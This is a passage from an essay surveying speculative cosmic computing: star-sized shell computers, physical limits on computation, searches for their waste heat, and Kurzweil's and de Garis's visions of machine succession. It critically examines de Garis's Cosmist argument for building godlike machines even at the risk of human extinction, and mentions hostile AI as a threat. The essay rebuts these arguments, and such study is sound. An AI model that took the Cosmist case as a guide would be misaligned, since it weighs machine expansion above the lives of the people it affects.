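At 300 kelvin, the shell's radius is about 1.7 times the Earth's distance from the Sun, and a signal takes about half an hour to cross from one side to the other. At 50 kelvin, erasing a bit takes a sixth as much energy, so the same sunlight can power six times as many erasures. But a surface at 50 kelvin radiates far less per square metre, so the radius must grow to about 60 times the Earth's distance from the Sun, well beyond Neptune, and the crossing takes about 17 hours.

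The rate of erasures is proportional to 1/T and the crossing time to 1/T². Halving the shell's temperature therefore doubles its computing rate but makes signals take four times as long to cross it. A mind that needed one full crossing for each thought would have about 18,000 thoughts a year at 300 kelvin and about 500 at 50 kelvin, though each thought at the lower temperature could involve about 200 times as many erasures.

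Cooling a shell stops helping at some point because the sky is at about 3 kelvin. Sandberg calculated that a shell running on the difference between its own temperature and the sky's works best at 6 kelvin. Its radius would then be 6.8 × 10¹⁴ metres, and a signal would take 52 days to cross it. He called this far too large to be practical. His paper gives the capacity as 1.2 × 10⁵⁰ erasures a second, but this must be a mistake, since his own formula gives about 3.5 × 10⁴⁸. A forum post, *The theoretical computational limit of the Solar System*, gives 1.47 × 10⁴⁹ erasures a second as the most that the Sun's output could power at the temperature of the sky, but a shell that cold would need to be infinitely large.

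### Bradbury's nested shells

Bradbury's design is a set of nested shells around a star, running at different temperatures. Each shell is made of whatever computes best at its distance from the star and runs on the waste heat of the next shell in. He named it the Matrioshka brain, after the Russian nesting dolls, explaining that an idea needs a cool name to become popular. He estimated that a single shell might use about 30 per cent of the star's energy and a full set 80 to 90 per cent.

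Nesting does less for the total than this suggests. If a layer at temperature T₂ draws on heat that arrives at T₁, an ideal engine turns a fraction 1 − T₂/T₁ of it into work, and each erasure costs kT₂ ln 2. The number of erasures is then

(P/k ln 2) × (1/T₂ − 1/T₁).

When we add up the layers, every temperature between the star's and the outermost shell's cancels. With ideal engines, a nested brain erases exactly as many bits as its outermost shell could on its own. (Real solar cells are far from ideal, which is where Bradbury's gain comes from.)

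The inner layers add speed. In a brain with shells at 1,000, 300 and 50 kelvin, the innermost does only 4 per cent of the erasures and the middle one 12 per cent, but a signal crosses the innermost in less than three minutes. Urgent work can happen there, while the outer shell does work that can wait.

Sandberg suggested keeping memory outside as well, in cold stores like Zeus that orbit beyond a warm shell that does the processing. In *M-Brain memories*, Bradbury (1999) expected these brains to accumulate memories as they age and to need more and more room for them.

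### What the estimates assume

*Matrioshka Brains* (Bradbury, 1999) estimates that a computer powered by one star could perform about 10⁴² operations a second, a figure that others have used widely. The manuscript was not peer reviewed, and Bradbury described it to the list as "more a collection of notes". The figure is the Sun's power output multiplied by the efficiency of mechanical nanocomputers designed by the engineer Eric Drexler, which would carry out about 10¹⁶ instructions per joule.

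Seth Lloyd, a physicist at MIT, took a different starting point. Lloyd (1999), in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, published in *Nature* the following year, asked how quickly any physical system can change from one distinguishable state to another. Quantum mechanics requires a time of at least πħ/2E, where E is the system's average energy, so a computer can perform at most

2E/πħ

operations a second. It makes no difference whether one fast gate uses all the energy or many slow gates share it. For one kilogram, with E = mc², the limit is 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. That is about four thousand times as many operations as a shell at 300 kelvin could pay for in erasures with the whole output of the Sun.

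| Estimate | Amount per second | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Bradbury | 10⁴² operations | The Sun's whole output, and computers about as efficient as Drexler's |
| Landauer limit at 300 kelvin | 10⁴⁷ erasures | The Sun's whole output, all spent on erasing bits |
| Landauer limit at the temperature of the sky | 1.5 × 10⁴⁹ erasures | The same, with an infinitely large shell |
| Lloyd, for all the planets' heavier elements | 10⁷⁷ operations | All the energy of their mass drives logic gates, and no step needs to erase anything |

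Bradbury's figure is the only one based on a detailed design, though nobody has built it. The figure is 100,000 times lower than the Landauer limit, but it counts instructions rather than bit changes. Each instruction changes many bits, so a computer that reached the limit would do much less than 100,000 times as much useful work.

Lloyd's limit is much higher because it depends on how much energy a computer contains, while the Landauer limit depends on how much it turns into heat. A reversible gate can draw energy from a store and return it afterwards. In an ordinary laptop, nearly all the energy is in the mass of its particles and does no computing. Using that energy would mean converting the kilogram into radiation, which would be at about 600 million kelvin in a volume of one litre. Lloyd pointed out that small quantum computers already switch as fast as the energy in their gates allows,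 but warned that there is no guarantee anyone will ever reach the larger limits.

Reversible computing could in principle let a shell exceed 10⁴⁷ operations a second without using more power. However, it needs extra circuits and memory, and extra time to undo the intermediate steps. Bradbury acknowledged in December 1999 that there would be some such tradeoff.

### Errors and raw material

No computer can be entirely reversible, because correcting an error means erasing it, turning several possible wrong states into one right state. Thermal noise flips a bit with a probability proportional to e^(−E/kT), where E is the height of the energy barrier between 0 and 1. For a barrier about as high as a chemical bond, 10⁻¹⁹ joules, this factor is 3 × 10⁻¹¹ at 300 kelvin and about 10⁻⁶³ at 50 kelvin. Thermal errors are therefore extremely rare in a cold computer, but cosmic rays and faults in the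 program still cause other errors.

Sandberg found that error correction can cause runaway heating. Correcting errors warms the computer, and a warmer computer makes more errors. If a large computer gets too hot, it keeps heating up until it reaches a new equilibrium above 2,400 kelvin. By his estimate of the temperatures molecular machinery can withstand, the computer would fail long before then.

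The supply of raw material also limits cold shells. Sandberg estimated that the solar system, excluding the Sun, contains 1.7 × 10²⁶ kilograms of elements heavier than helium, or 28 Earth masses. This would provide 200 kilograms per square metre for the 300-kelvin shell. The 50-kelvin shell would get 160 grams per square metre, about the weight of two layers of office paper, and the 6-kelvin shell only 0.03 grams, a layer a few dozen atoms thick. Builders would have to make all the computers, memory, mirrors and repair machines from this supply, unless they could also extract material from the Sun.

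In *Matrioshka Brain*, a short paper in a University of Leicester student journal, Eddison, Marsden and colleagues (2017) concluded that a Matrioshka brain would take more resources than are available. They estimated that it would be 9 × 10¹⁸ times as powerful as the leading supercomputer of the day. That is about 10³⁶ operations a second, a millionth of Bradbury's figure.

Denser matter would shorten the distances. Sandberg imagined Chronos, a ball of quark matter about 100 kilometres in radius with half the mass of a star cluster. A signal would cross it in less than a millisecond. But that much mass forms a black hole once it fits within a radius of about 740,000 kilometres. Sandberg relied on rapid rotation to prevent collapse, but Chronos would need thousands of times more angular momentum than a ball that small could have, even if it spun at nearly the speed of light.

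### Whether a shell can be one mind

In a later post, *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, Sandberg compared delays in large computers with those in the human brain. Signals in the brain take up to a tenth of a second and neurons fire at most about 100 times a second, so a message arrives within about ten cycles. If the 300-kelvin shell kept the same ratio, each of its units could act only once every three minutes, and one second of human thought would take it nearly five hours, or a week at 50 kelvin.

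The shell's processors could instead stay fast. If they switch once every picosecond (10⁻¹² seconds), they go through more than 10¹⁵ cycles while a message crosses the shell. A neuron would take half a million years to fire that many times.

Sandberg thought a mind might cope with long internal signal delays if it had enough layers. In people, fast local systems handle most perception and movement, and consciousness lags by several hundred milliseconds, yet people feel that they consciously direct their actions. They also still feel like one person after surgeons cut the main connection between the two halves of their brain. A far larger mind might likewise have many layers, with the highest very slow and the lowest very fast, and still experience itself as acting in real time.

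These human cases involve delays of less than a second, so they offer little support for the idea of a single mind whose parts wait 10¹⁵ cycles for an answer. A part might have changed beyond recognition by the time its message arrived. A shell of fast minds that write to each other seems more like a civilisation than a person. The delay doesn't matter for calculations such as Bostrom's, which use Bradbury's figure to count separate human-sized minds that don't need to wait for one another.

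On the list, Rik van Riel objected more simply that he could not see what such a huge brain would think about, because nobody could supply it with enough information to keep it busy. Bradbury's comments in December suggest a partial answer. He thought that dealing with peers takes deeper thought than surviving in an environment, so other brains would be the main challenge. A solitary brain would have to entertain itself, or it could suspend itself for long periods and use energy only to repair damage.

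### How the list read Dyson and Tipler

Dyson had already described a mind that sleeps to save energy, and several list members read him as a source of design rules. In *Life in an Open Universe*, Moss (1998) liked the limits in Dyson's scheme because they make it easier to predict what life could become. He dismissed Tipler's Omega Point as "omniboring" because there is little to discuss about a being that knows everything. He also asked whether growing complexity would eventually stop very large Jupiter brains from working.

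Sandberg replied that Dyson had ignored reversible computing, and he then asked how slowly a mind's memory can grow without condemning the mind to repeat itself. A computer with N bits has 2ᴺ possible states, so it can go t steps without repeating itself only if

N ≥ log₂ t.

A computer needs only 333 bits of memory to run for 10¹⁰⁰ steps without repeating a state, though a mind that merely counted upwards would also avoid repetition. To avoid it forever, a computer with a fixed memory density must grow in radius at least as fast as the cube root of the logarithm of time.

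In his 1999 paper, Sandberg shared Tipler's worry that life in Dyson's scenario must keep spreading while signals between its parts require more and more energy, but noted Dyson's calculation that contact can last indefinitely if the exchange slows down enough. Tipler's mind needs particles with enough possible states to hold its growing memory, but if there are too many states, the heat of the collapsing universe creates particles that use up the mind's energy supply. Sandberg thought the new evidence for a cosmological constant might be the biggest threat to both schemes.

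### Looking for the waste heat

A star-sized computer must eventually release the energy it uses as heat, and Dyson proposed in 1960 that astronomers look for this heat in the infrared. A shell at 300 kelvin shines most brightly at a wavelength of about 10 micrometres. In 2009 Richard Carrigan of Fermilab published a search through about 11,000 sources recorded by the satellite IRAS. The search could have detected a complete shell around a star like the Sun out to about 1,000 light-years, but he found only a few ambiguous candidates.

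In 2015, Roger Griffith and colleagues used data from the infrared satellite WISE to look for galaxies full of such shells. Among about 100,000 galaxies, they found none that turned more than 85 per cent of its starlight into infrared heat. Fifty may have turned more than half of their starlight into such heat, but dust around newly formed stars can produce the same glow.

In 2024 Matías Suazo and colleagues at Project Hephaistos searched about five million stars for partial shells and reported seven candidates, all small red stars. Tongtian Ren, Michael Garrett and Andrew Siemion soon found radio sources that appear close to three of them in the sky but are probably dusty galaxies far behind the stars. Sharper radio images of one of these sources, published in 2025, supported that explanation. None of these searches has produced a confirmed shell.

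These searches mostly tested for warm shells. At 22 micrometres, the longest wavelength WISE observed, a 50-kelvin shell is only about 2 per cent as bright as a 300-kelvin shell with the same power, so the satellite could detect it only out to a seventh of the distance. The Hephaistos search also started from stars visible in ordinary light, but a complete Matrioshka brain would hide its star. Bradbury expected brains to grow colder and harder to see as they age and add storage. He thought a galaxy converted entirely into computers would look like a very cold point of light.

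The astronomers Gregory Laughlin and Fred Adams later described a computer made of shells in the dust that a dying star sheds. Centauri Dreams' *A Black Cloud of Computation* (2021) reports that natural clouds, such as those in which stars form, give off a much wider range of wavelengths than a body at a single temperature, so astronomers should be able to distinguish such a computer from a natural cloud.

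## Kurzweil and de Garis: filling the universe as a purpose

Members of the Extropians list mostly treated star-sized computers as an engineering problem, but Ray Kurzweil and Hugo de Garis made filling the universe a cause for people now living. Kurzweil, an American inventor whose products include a reading machine for the blind, described it as where his readers' own technology was heading. De Garis, an Australian-born researcher who led projects to build artificial brains, told his audiences that they would have to choose for or against it and that the choice would probably end in war.

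### The fate of the universe as a decision

Kurzweil starts from what he calls the law of accelerating returns, which holds that each advance in computing makes the next one easier to design, so progress is exponential. In the epilogue of *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he applied this law to every planet with life. He argued that life inevitably produces a species that makes technology, and that this species inevitably builds computers. The computers improve much faster than the species evolves and soon overtake it. The two then merge, as the species replaces its brain region by region.

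Only the destruction of the species and its technology can stop this. Kurzweil listed as possible causes nuclear war, engineered viruses, software viruses and microscopic robots (nanobots) that never stop copying themselves. He gave a planet in the Earth's position a better than even chance of avoiding such destruction.

He then estimated how much room intelligence has to grow. A human brain does about 2 calculations a second in each cubic micrometre, and circuits made of carbon nanotubes might do a trillion times as many. All human brains together weigh about 10 billion kilograms, a tiny fraction of the Earth's mass, and the rest of the solar system computes almost nothing. Kurzweil expected exponential growth to fill this gap and then continue across the galaxy and the universe. He thought intelligence would eventually become more powerful than gravity and the other forces that cosmologists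 study, so whether the universe collapses or expands for ever is "a decision yet to be made". In his Edge talk *The Intelligent Universe*, he predicted that human intelligence would "trump cosmology", though not necessarily in biological form.

Kurzweil gave the example of an asteroid. One apparently hit the Earth 65 million years ago, but he said our descendants will see the next one coming and destroy it. A small effort is enough, because changing an asteroid's speed by two centimetres a second ten years before impact moves it by about the Earth's radius. The expansion of the universe can't be changed this way, since no known process can alter dark energy, and Kurzweil didn't propose one.

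### Six epochs

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) divided the history of the universe into six epochs. Each epoch uses the information processing of the previous one to produce a new and faster kind.

| Epoch | Kurzweil's title | What holds the information |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Physics and chemistry | Atoms and molecules |
| 2 | Biology and DNA | DNA |
| 3 | Brains | Animal brains |
| 4 | Technology | Human inventions, from papyrus to hard drives |
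| 5 | The merger of human technology with human intelligence | Brains joined to computers |
| 6 | The universe wakes up | Matter throughout the universe |

Kurzweil's last epoch begins when computing has filled the solar system. He estimated that 0.05 per cent of the solar system's matter could perform 10⁶⁹ calculations a second if engineers got close to the physical limits, and that our civilisation would reach capacities of this order early in the twenty-second century. Computing has so far grown because components have shrunk and people have made more of them. When he wrote, the number of chips was increasing by 8.3 per cent a year. Once components can't shrink any further and all the useful matter in the solar system is computing, growth can continue only by spreading beyond it.

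Kurzweil imagined that nanobots, rather than biological humans, would carry intelligence to other planetary systems. Swarms of many trillions of these tiny self-copying probes would fly at close to the speed of light. The few that landed in another planetary system would multiply and receive their software by transmission from home. Alternatively, each nanobot could carry part of the software, and the new colony could catch later arrivals to collect the rest.

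Kurzweil also changed his mind about other civilisations. In 1999 he thought it likely that intelligence was growing elsewhere too, and that visiting machines might be too small for us to notice. By 2005 he thought, like Tipler, that we were probably alone. If accelerating returns hold everywhere, a civilisation with radio needs only a century or two to harness the entire output of its star, and the sky should be full of signals. Kurzweil took the absence of signals as evidence that there are no other civilisations, but it could equally mean that civilisations don't keep accelerating.

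If Kurzweil is right, nobody else will wake the universe up. In the book's *Epilogue*, he rejects the common view that science has steadily shown how unimportant we are. He writes that humans began the evolution of technology and that it will continue "until the entire universe is at our fingertips". A universe saturated with intelligence would perform about 10⁹⁰ calculations a second. He hopes that intelligence might then spread to other universes and exceed any finite limit, though he calls this speculative.

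### Why the speed of light is the weak point

Kurzweil's figure for the universe is 10²¹ times his figure for the solar system. If computing doubled every year, it would grow by that factor in 70 years. But once all the local matter is in use, a civilisation can only gain capacity by reaching new stars, and the number within reach after t years is at most

N = (4/3)πρ(ct)³,

where ρ is the number of stars per unit of volume and c is the speed of light. In 70 years a front moving at light speed reaches about 6,000 stars. Capacity would grow by a factor of about 6,000 instead of 10²¹.

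Territory grows at most as the cube of time, so any exponential eventually outgrows it. As with Moravec's robots, after t years of expansion new territory adds at most a fraction 3/t each year, so even 8.3 per cent a year, the rate at which the number of chips was growing, becomes impossible after 36 years. Expansion can continue for billions of years, but each year adds a smaller fraction to what already exists. The law of accelerating returns therefore cannot take intelligence from one solar system to the whole universe, as Kurzweil needs it to.

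Kurzweil saw the speed of light as a problem and looked for ways around it. He dismissed experiments in which photons seemed to travel faster than light, because they could carry no information. He described an experiment in Geneva by the physicist Nicolas Gisin, in which pairs of photons seven miles apart gave matching results at the same moment. This can't carry a message either, since nobody can choose which result a photon will give. In *The technology of universal intelligence*, Kurzweil mentioned wormholes, shortcuts through space that appear in the equations of general relativity but have never been observed. He called faster-than-light travel speculative and said his projections for this century did not assume it.

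Without such a shortcut, civilisations in distant groups of galaxies could not consult one another across the event horizon, so nobody could decide the fate of the whole universe. In 1999 Kurzweil had treated the cosmological constant, which would create that horizon, as a secondary matter.

### What Kurzweil kept in 2024

In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil keeps the six epochs and places humanity in the fourth. He still expects a computer to pass a demanding version of the Turing test, in which it must converse like a human, by 2029, which would open the fifth epoch. He predicts that by 2045 people will have extended their minds millions of times over by connecting their brains to computers, which he calls the Singularity. In the sixth epoch, intelligence spreads through the universe and turns ordinary matter into computronium. When he surveys the six epochs, he gives this one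 a single sentence and no date. Most of the book concerns the coming decades, including work, health and the dangers of new technology.

Kurzweil reports that a dollar came to buy about 11,200 times as much computing as it did in 2005, doubling roughly every 16 months. This is good evidence for accelerating returns on Earth, where a signal can reach any place in a fraction of a second, but it doesn't address the light-speed problem.

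### De Garis's artilect

De Garis had been raising the prospect of godlike machines since *What If AI Succeeds?* (1989), which called for a world conference on who or what should be the planet's dominant species. He named these machines artilects, short for "artificial intellects". His fullest account is *The Artilect War*, published as a book in 2005. A 2001 version with the same title already contains the main argument, and a short 2008 conference paper, also called *The Artilect War*, adds the arithmetic.

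A brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, each with some 10⁴ connections that signal at most 10 times a second, for a total of about 10¹⁶ bits a second. De Garis assumed that engineers would store one bit on every atom by about 2020 and switch it in a femtosecond, or 10⁻¹⁵ seconds. A hand-held artilect could then flip about 10⁴⁰ bits a second. One the size of an asteroid could flip 10⁵², which is 10³⁶ times the brain's rate.

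Commercial memory is still far from one bit per atom. De Garis knew that ordinary circuits of this density would explode from their own heat, so he relied on reversible computing. But reversible computing has to run slowly to save energy, which is hard to reconcile with switching every femtosecond.

De Garis's colleagues objected that capacity isn't intelligence, and he partly agreed. The best supercomputers of 2008 were already close to the brain's 10¹⁶ bits a second but, as he wrote, far from intelligent by human standards. He replied that nature builds intelligent brains out of molecules, so scientists will sooner or later learn to do so too. This supports the claim that people can build an intelligent machine, but it doesn't show that a machine with 10³⁶ times the capacity would be 10³⁶ times as intelligent, or explain what that would mean.

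### The Cosmist argument

De Garis expected politics to divide over artilects. He called those who want to build them Cosmists, and said that for them it would be a kind of religion for scientists. In premises, their argument runs as follows:

1. Machines can have at least a trillion trillion (10²⁴) times the processing capacity of a human brain.
2. Once scientists understand how brains work, engineers can turn this capacity into intelligence.
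3. More intelligent beings are worth more, so one artilect is worth a trillion trillion human beings.
4. Humanity is one primitive species on one small planet, so on a cosmic scale its survival hardly matters.
5. If nobody builds artilects, evolution stops at the human level and the universe loses everything they would have been, which is a "cosmic tragedy".
6. Humanity should therefore build artilects even at the risk that they exterminate it.

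The third premise treats capacity as worth. De Garis's figure for an artilect's worth, a trillion trillion, is the same as his figure for its capacity, and he gives no other reason for it. He puts the word "worth" in quotation marks, but the argument works only if he means it literally. If one artilect is worth 10²⁴ people, it is worth about 10¹⁴ times as much as everyone now alive. Even a one in a hundred trillion chance of success would then justify certain extinction. Given the third premise, no estimate of the danger could change the conclusion.

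One of de Garis's own examples counts against measuring worth by computing capacity. He writes that a grain of sugar has trillions of times the potential computing capacity of a human brain, yet nobody thinks a grain of sugar is worth more than a person. A Cosmist can reply that the sugar isn't organised to think. But then the worth comes from the thoughts, experiences or works that the organisation produces, and these need not increase in proportion to the number of bits.

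In de Garis's best-known illustration, an alien visits the Earth three billion years ago and alters the DNA of all bacteria so that they can never evolve into larger creatures, which means there will be no Einstein and no Beethoven's Ninth. Most people would call that a loss, even though larger creatures have eaten enormous numbers of bacteria. He argues that humans who refuse to build artilects likewise prevent the works of the artilects' equivalent of Beethoven.

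The comparison leaves out that bacteria, as far as anyone knows, have no wishes or feelings, and that they survived the rise of animals in vast numbers. We also know why Beethoven matters to us, whereas de Garis says we are too stupid to recognise what artilects would create. A Cosmist is therefore asking people to risk their lives for something none of them could appreciate.

According to de Garis, the Cosmists also argue that human curiosity, the profits of a huge robot industry and military rivalry between the United States and China will all make artilects hard to stop. These predictions may be reasons to expect artilects, but they don't show that artilects are desirable.

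### The Terran case

De Garis called the opponents Terrans, after the Latin word for earth. Their main argument is that a sufficiently superior machine might see humans as pests and could exterminate them easily. People swat mosquitoes without stopping to admire their complexity. Nobody could be sure that artilects would be grateful to the species that made them, and they might not care whether humans survive.

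The Terrans have a technical reason for this doubt. De Garis thought brain-like machines would be too complex to design by hand, so engineers would breed them by testing many variants and building on the best performers. Engineers could select for good performance without understanding what produced it, and they would have no reliable way to predict how an artilect would behave.

Terrans also object that the Cosmists have no right to take this risk for everyone. If the artilects turn hostile, they will kill people who never wanted them built. The danger is zero only if no one builds them.

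A third group, the Cyborgs, hope to avoid the conflict by adding artilect components to their own brains. Terrans regard an advanced Cyborg as an artilect that is more frightening because it is hard to recognise. De Garis called the Cyborg solution naive, since it would work only if all of humanity changed at the same rate.

The case against building artilects is strong even without the next step de Garis's Terrans take, killing the Cosmists. The Terrans reason that a few million deaths are better than billions. But that comparison holds only if laws, inspections and treaties have failed and the killing stays in the millions, and de Garis expected the death toll to go higher.

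### A war with billions of deaths

In his scenario, household robots improve until their owners begin to worry. Political parties form, and opponents assassinate the heads of robot companies and burn down factories. The Terrans know that artilects will be impossible to defeat once they exist, so they plan to strike first by seizing a world government and purging the Cosmists. The Cosmists can follow the same reasoning and arm themselves in advance.

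An earlier version of de Garis's scenario allowed a less violent outcome. Finney (1997), in *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans*, summarised an interview in which de Garis described the Cosmists escaping from an Earth under Terran rule, much as Moravec's Exes leave Earth. Terrans would have little reason to trust such a separation, because artilects built elsewhere could return.

De Garis predicted "gigadeath", or billions of deaths, by extending a graph of past wars. He put the Napoleonic Wars at 1 million deaths, the First World War at 20 million and the Second at 50 to 100 million. On these figures the toll doubles about every 21 years, so a major war around 2080 would kill some 7 billion people. Historians usually give several million for the Napoleonic Wars, and starting from 4 million lowers the projection to about 1.6 billion. The trend in death tolls across three wars can't be used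 to predict whether a fourth will happen.

De Garis also took his audiences' responses as a warning. At the end of his talks he asked whether humanity should build artilects despite the risk of extinction. He had expected about a tenth to say yes, but usually between 40 and 60 percent did. People who attend a talk on artilects aren't a representative sample of humanity, and raising a hand for or against building them doesn't mean someone would kill over it.

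### De Garis's own position

For about ten years de Garis presented both sides without choosing. When friends accused him of hypocrisy, he said he was a Cosmist at heart. He wrote that building godlike machines filled him with religious awe, and that never building them would be a tragedy. In public he took the Terran side, because he thought people should have the chance to stop the Cosmists before it was too late.

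He called this state of mind "schizophrenic". He wanted to be remembered as the father of the artificial brain, but the thought of becoming the "father of gigadeath" horrified him. The Nazis had murdered his second wife's mother at Auschwitz, and he wrote that he had lived for years with the consequences of genocide. He still continued his research. He thought that near-human intelligence was decades away and that robots would first free people from dull and dangerous work. He expected to die before the war but feared for his grandchildren.

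### Whether humans take part

Kurzweil and de Garis debated the matter in a BBC programme, *Human V2.0*, Kurzweil as the optimist and de Garis as the pessimist. Kurzweil expects humans to take part in the expansion by becoming beings whose minds, at the Singularity, will have an artificial part with millions of times the capacity of the biological part. He calls the result an extension of ourselves. De Garis describes nearly the same being when he imagines a mother who adds a grain of computing matter to her newborn's brain. Human thought would then take up only a trillionth of the brain's capacity, and he thinks the mother would in effect have killed her child.

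The two therefore disagree less about the technology than about whether a person survives the change. Kurzweil holds that a person is a pattern that persists while its material changes. But a pattern that grows a millionfold keeps little of its original form. Kurzweil himself quotes the novelist Vernor Vinge's doubt about such a mind: "what fellow feeling can it have with the soul that it was originally?"

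Even if the merged beings are still human, not everyone will be among them. Kurzweil predicted in 1999 that by 2099 people without implants would be unable to hold a meaningful conversation with those who have them. De Garis thought this uneven change would start the war.

If machines wiped out humanity and then filled the universe, a Cosmist would call the outcome a success, but Kurzweil counts robots that harm their creators among the ways a civilisation can fail. Yet Kurzweil's path also puts people at risk. He said only that the chance of getting through the century was better than even, and he didn't ask whether people would accept those odds because he considered technological advance unstoppable. De Garis asked his audiences whether they would accept such a risk, and about half said yes.

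## How cosmic scale made succession look like destiny

Kurzweil and de Garis disagreed about whether people would survive the change, but like most writers in this tradition, both connected the change with the size of the universe. The table compares the futures they described with those described by the others.

| Vision | What drives the expansion | End state | What becomes of humans | Cosmology required | Has evidence ruled it out? |
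|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dyson's slow intelligence | The need to stay cool and keep thinking | Endless thought at an ever slower pace | Descendants live on in new bodies | Expansion that keeps slowing, or dark energy that fades fast enough | Yes, if dark energy is constant |
| Tipler's self-copying probes | The urge to explore and settle | Probes at every star in the galaxy | They launch the probes, and escaped probes may succeed them | None in particular | No, though nobody has built such a probe |
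| Hanson's race for empty stars | Selection for speed | A fast frontier with a used-up region behind it | Left open | None in particular | No, though nobody has found traces of an earlier wave |
| Tipler's Omega Point | Life's need to control the collapse | Infinite computation before a final point | They return as simulations | A closed universe that collapses unevenly | Yes, in its 1994 form |
| Moravec's Exes and cyberspace | Competition for matter | All settled matter computes | They become Exes or AIs, or survive as simulations | None in particular | No |
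| Bradbury's Matrioshka brains | The wish to use all of a star's light | Nested shells of computers | Left open | None in particular | No, though searches have confirmed no example |
| Kurzweil's six epochs | Accelerating returns | A universe saturated with intelligence | They merge with machines | A way round the speed of light | The pace conflicts with known physics, but a slower expansion does not |
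| De Garis's artilects | The Cosmists' wish to build godlike machines | Minds beyond human understanding | Possibly extinction | None in particular | No, though his technical forecast for 2020 failed |

Dyson's scheme and the Omega Point depend on how the universe ends, because in both of them thought continues forever. Most of the other visions need only space, time and machines able to use them, and billions of galaxies remain within reach despite the accelerating expansion. We therefore can't tell from cosmology whether machines will succeed humans. The case for succession rests on five arguments that start from the size or the future of the universe.

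These arguments support different claims. "Machine succession will happen" is a forecast. "It cannot be stopped" means it would happen whatever people decided, and "it ought to happen" is a value judgement. A forecast may come true only because nobody tried to prevent the event, and something unstoppable may be bad, as death usually is.

### Machines are better suited to space

Moravec opened *Pigs in Cyberspace* by pointing out that humans evolved for life on Earth. Machines have already gone farther and seen more, and as they become smarter, Moravec wrote, "space will be theirs". Platt added that robots need no air, don't get disoriented without gravity and are easy to shield from radiation.

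The science journalist Adam Becker attacks plans for endless human expansion into space in his book *More Everything Forever* (2025), but he agrees with Moravec that human bodies are poorly suited to living there. Falk (2025), in *Book Review*, quotes Becker's verdict that Mars has too much radiation, too little gravity, no air and dirt "made of poison". Becker concludes that people will stay on Earth, while Moravec expects machines to take over everything beyond it.

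Moravec's conclusion that space will belong to machines requires machines that work for themselves. In 1992, every machine that had travelled farther than people was a tool. The two Voyager spacecraft, for example, sent their pictures to scientists on Earth, who had decided where to point the cameras. Much better robots could still work this way. Moravec's conclusion therefore depends on some way for machines to acquire aims of their own, such as his bankrupt companies, whose research divisions lose their owners.

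Interstellar travel would be slow for machines too. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), the chapter on Kurzweil in Becker's book, gives the top speed of the Parker Solar Probe, the fastest spacecraft so far, as 0.064 per cent of the speed of light. The probe gets that fast only by falling towards the Sun. At that speed, the trip to the nearest star would take about 6,600 years. A machine could switch itself off for the journey, so the distance would delay machine explorers but not stop them. The argument supports a forecast that machines will do most of the exploring, but it doesn't give them a claim to Earth.

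### Competition rewards whoever expands

Hanson and Moravec both expect selection to decide who fills space, so in the long run most of what exists will come from the groups that expand. A larger universe strengthens this argument because it has room for more groups that might set out. If each of N groups has an independent chance p of launching, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

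With p at 1 per cent, ten groups give a chance of about 10 per cent, and a thousand groups give 99.996 per cent.

The calculation fails if the groups are not independent. Everyone who can now launch anything lives on one planet, uses much the same technology and answers to one of a few governments. A treaty or a technical obstacle would affect them all at once, reducing the thousand separate chances to closer to one. Selection also requires competitors that differ and pass on their differences. The argument therefore supports "cannot be stopped" only where nobody can coordinate, which is more likely among scattered colonies than before anyone has left Earth.

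Success in this competition also isn't evidence of merit. Moravec told Platt that technical progress "really is evolution", but evolution produces tapeworms as well as brains, and even the Exes he imagined have parasites.

### Physics requires life to take over everything

Tipler told Horgan that in a universe that ends in a crunch, life would have to "engulf and gain control over the entire universe" to survive. Flesh-and-blood humans couldn't do this because they can't exist in a universe smaller than the Planck length, so he considers superhuman AIs necessary in the far future.

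In 1994, this "would have to" stated only a condition. A climber has to carry oxygen to survive a long stay on a very high summit, but that doesn't show that she will carry it or reach the top. Tipler's later proof, if it were sound, would show that the takeover will happen and that nobody can stop it, but the proof has gaps at several steps.

Even a sound proof that physics guarantees life will reach the Omega Point would give nobody a reason or a duty to help, because no human decision could delay or prevent it. Tipler told Horgan that he hates the idea of a static utopia and that "the only good society is one which is ever advancing". That value judgement is separate from his physics, since he could hold it in a universe with no Omega Point, and someone else could accept the physics and dislike the result.

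### Earth will one day fail

Moravec also gave Platt a practical reason for people to change. The climate may shift as it did in the ice ages, the Sun may become unstable, incurable diseases may spread, or a comet may destroy the ecology. "Sooner or later," he said, "something big will come along that we cannot deal with." He thought people could survive such catastrophes by changing themselves in the most fundamental way.

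This argument starts from something most people want, and Earth won't stay habitable forever. But people might deflect a comet or settle elsewhere without giving way to machines. The Sun is no reason to hurry either, because Earth probably has about a billion habitable years left. Moravec expected robots to outdo people at every job within half a century.

Spreading out does reduce some risks. The philosopher David Thorstad, whom Becker quotes, says that humans could last a billion years only if the average yearly risk of extinction were no higher than one in a billion, which he finds implausible. (Even at that rate, the chance of lasting so long would be only 37 per cent.) A commenter on Manuel Del Río Rodríguez's forum post *More Everything Forever*, which has the same title as the book, replies that a civilisation with many independent settlements would be very hard to wipe out. For example,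 if each of ten settlements had a 1 per cent chance of dying out in a given century, and the causes were unrelated, the chance of losing all ten in that century would be 10⁻²⁰.

The commenter makes an exception for dangers that could reach every settlement, such as a hostile AI. Spreading out therefore protects well against comets and epidemics but poorly against one. Anyone who wants to expand for safety has a reason to avoid an uncontrolled machine succession.

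Other critics think talk of escape distracts people from problems they could solve on Earth. The astronomer Lucianne Walkowicz told Becker that the idea of a backup for humanity serves as a "Get Out of Jail Free card". *Cosmic escapism* (Times Higher Education, 1995), by the geophysicist Ivan Tolstoy and the philosopher Mary Midgley, reviewed Marshall Savage's plan to colonise the galaxy in eight steps. It argued that only beings far more cooperative than humans could carry out the plan, and that such beings could save the planet without leaving it. This is a good reply where people cause the damage, but cooperation can't prevent natural threats such as changes in the Sun.

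Moravec's remedy also works only if the machines count as us. He told Platt that robots "will be a continuation of us" and would no more mean our extinction than children mean the extinction of their parents. But children belong to the same species as their parents and don't take the world from them by outcompeting them. Moravec had a better argument for people who become machines. In high school he asked when a person would stop being human if someone replaced their neurons one at a time with artificial parts. That argument doesn't apply to robots that were never human, and in his scenario many of the minds that take over begin as companies.

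### Human concerns are small beside the future

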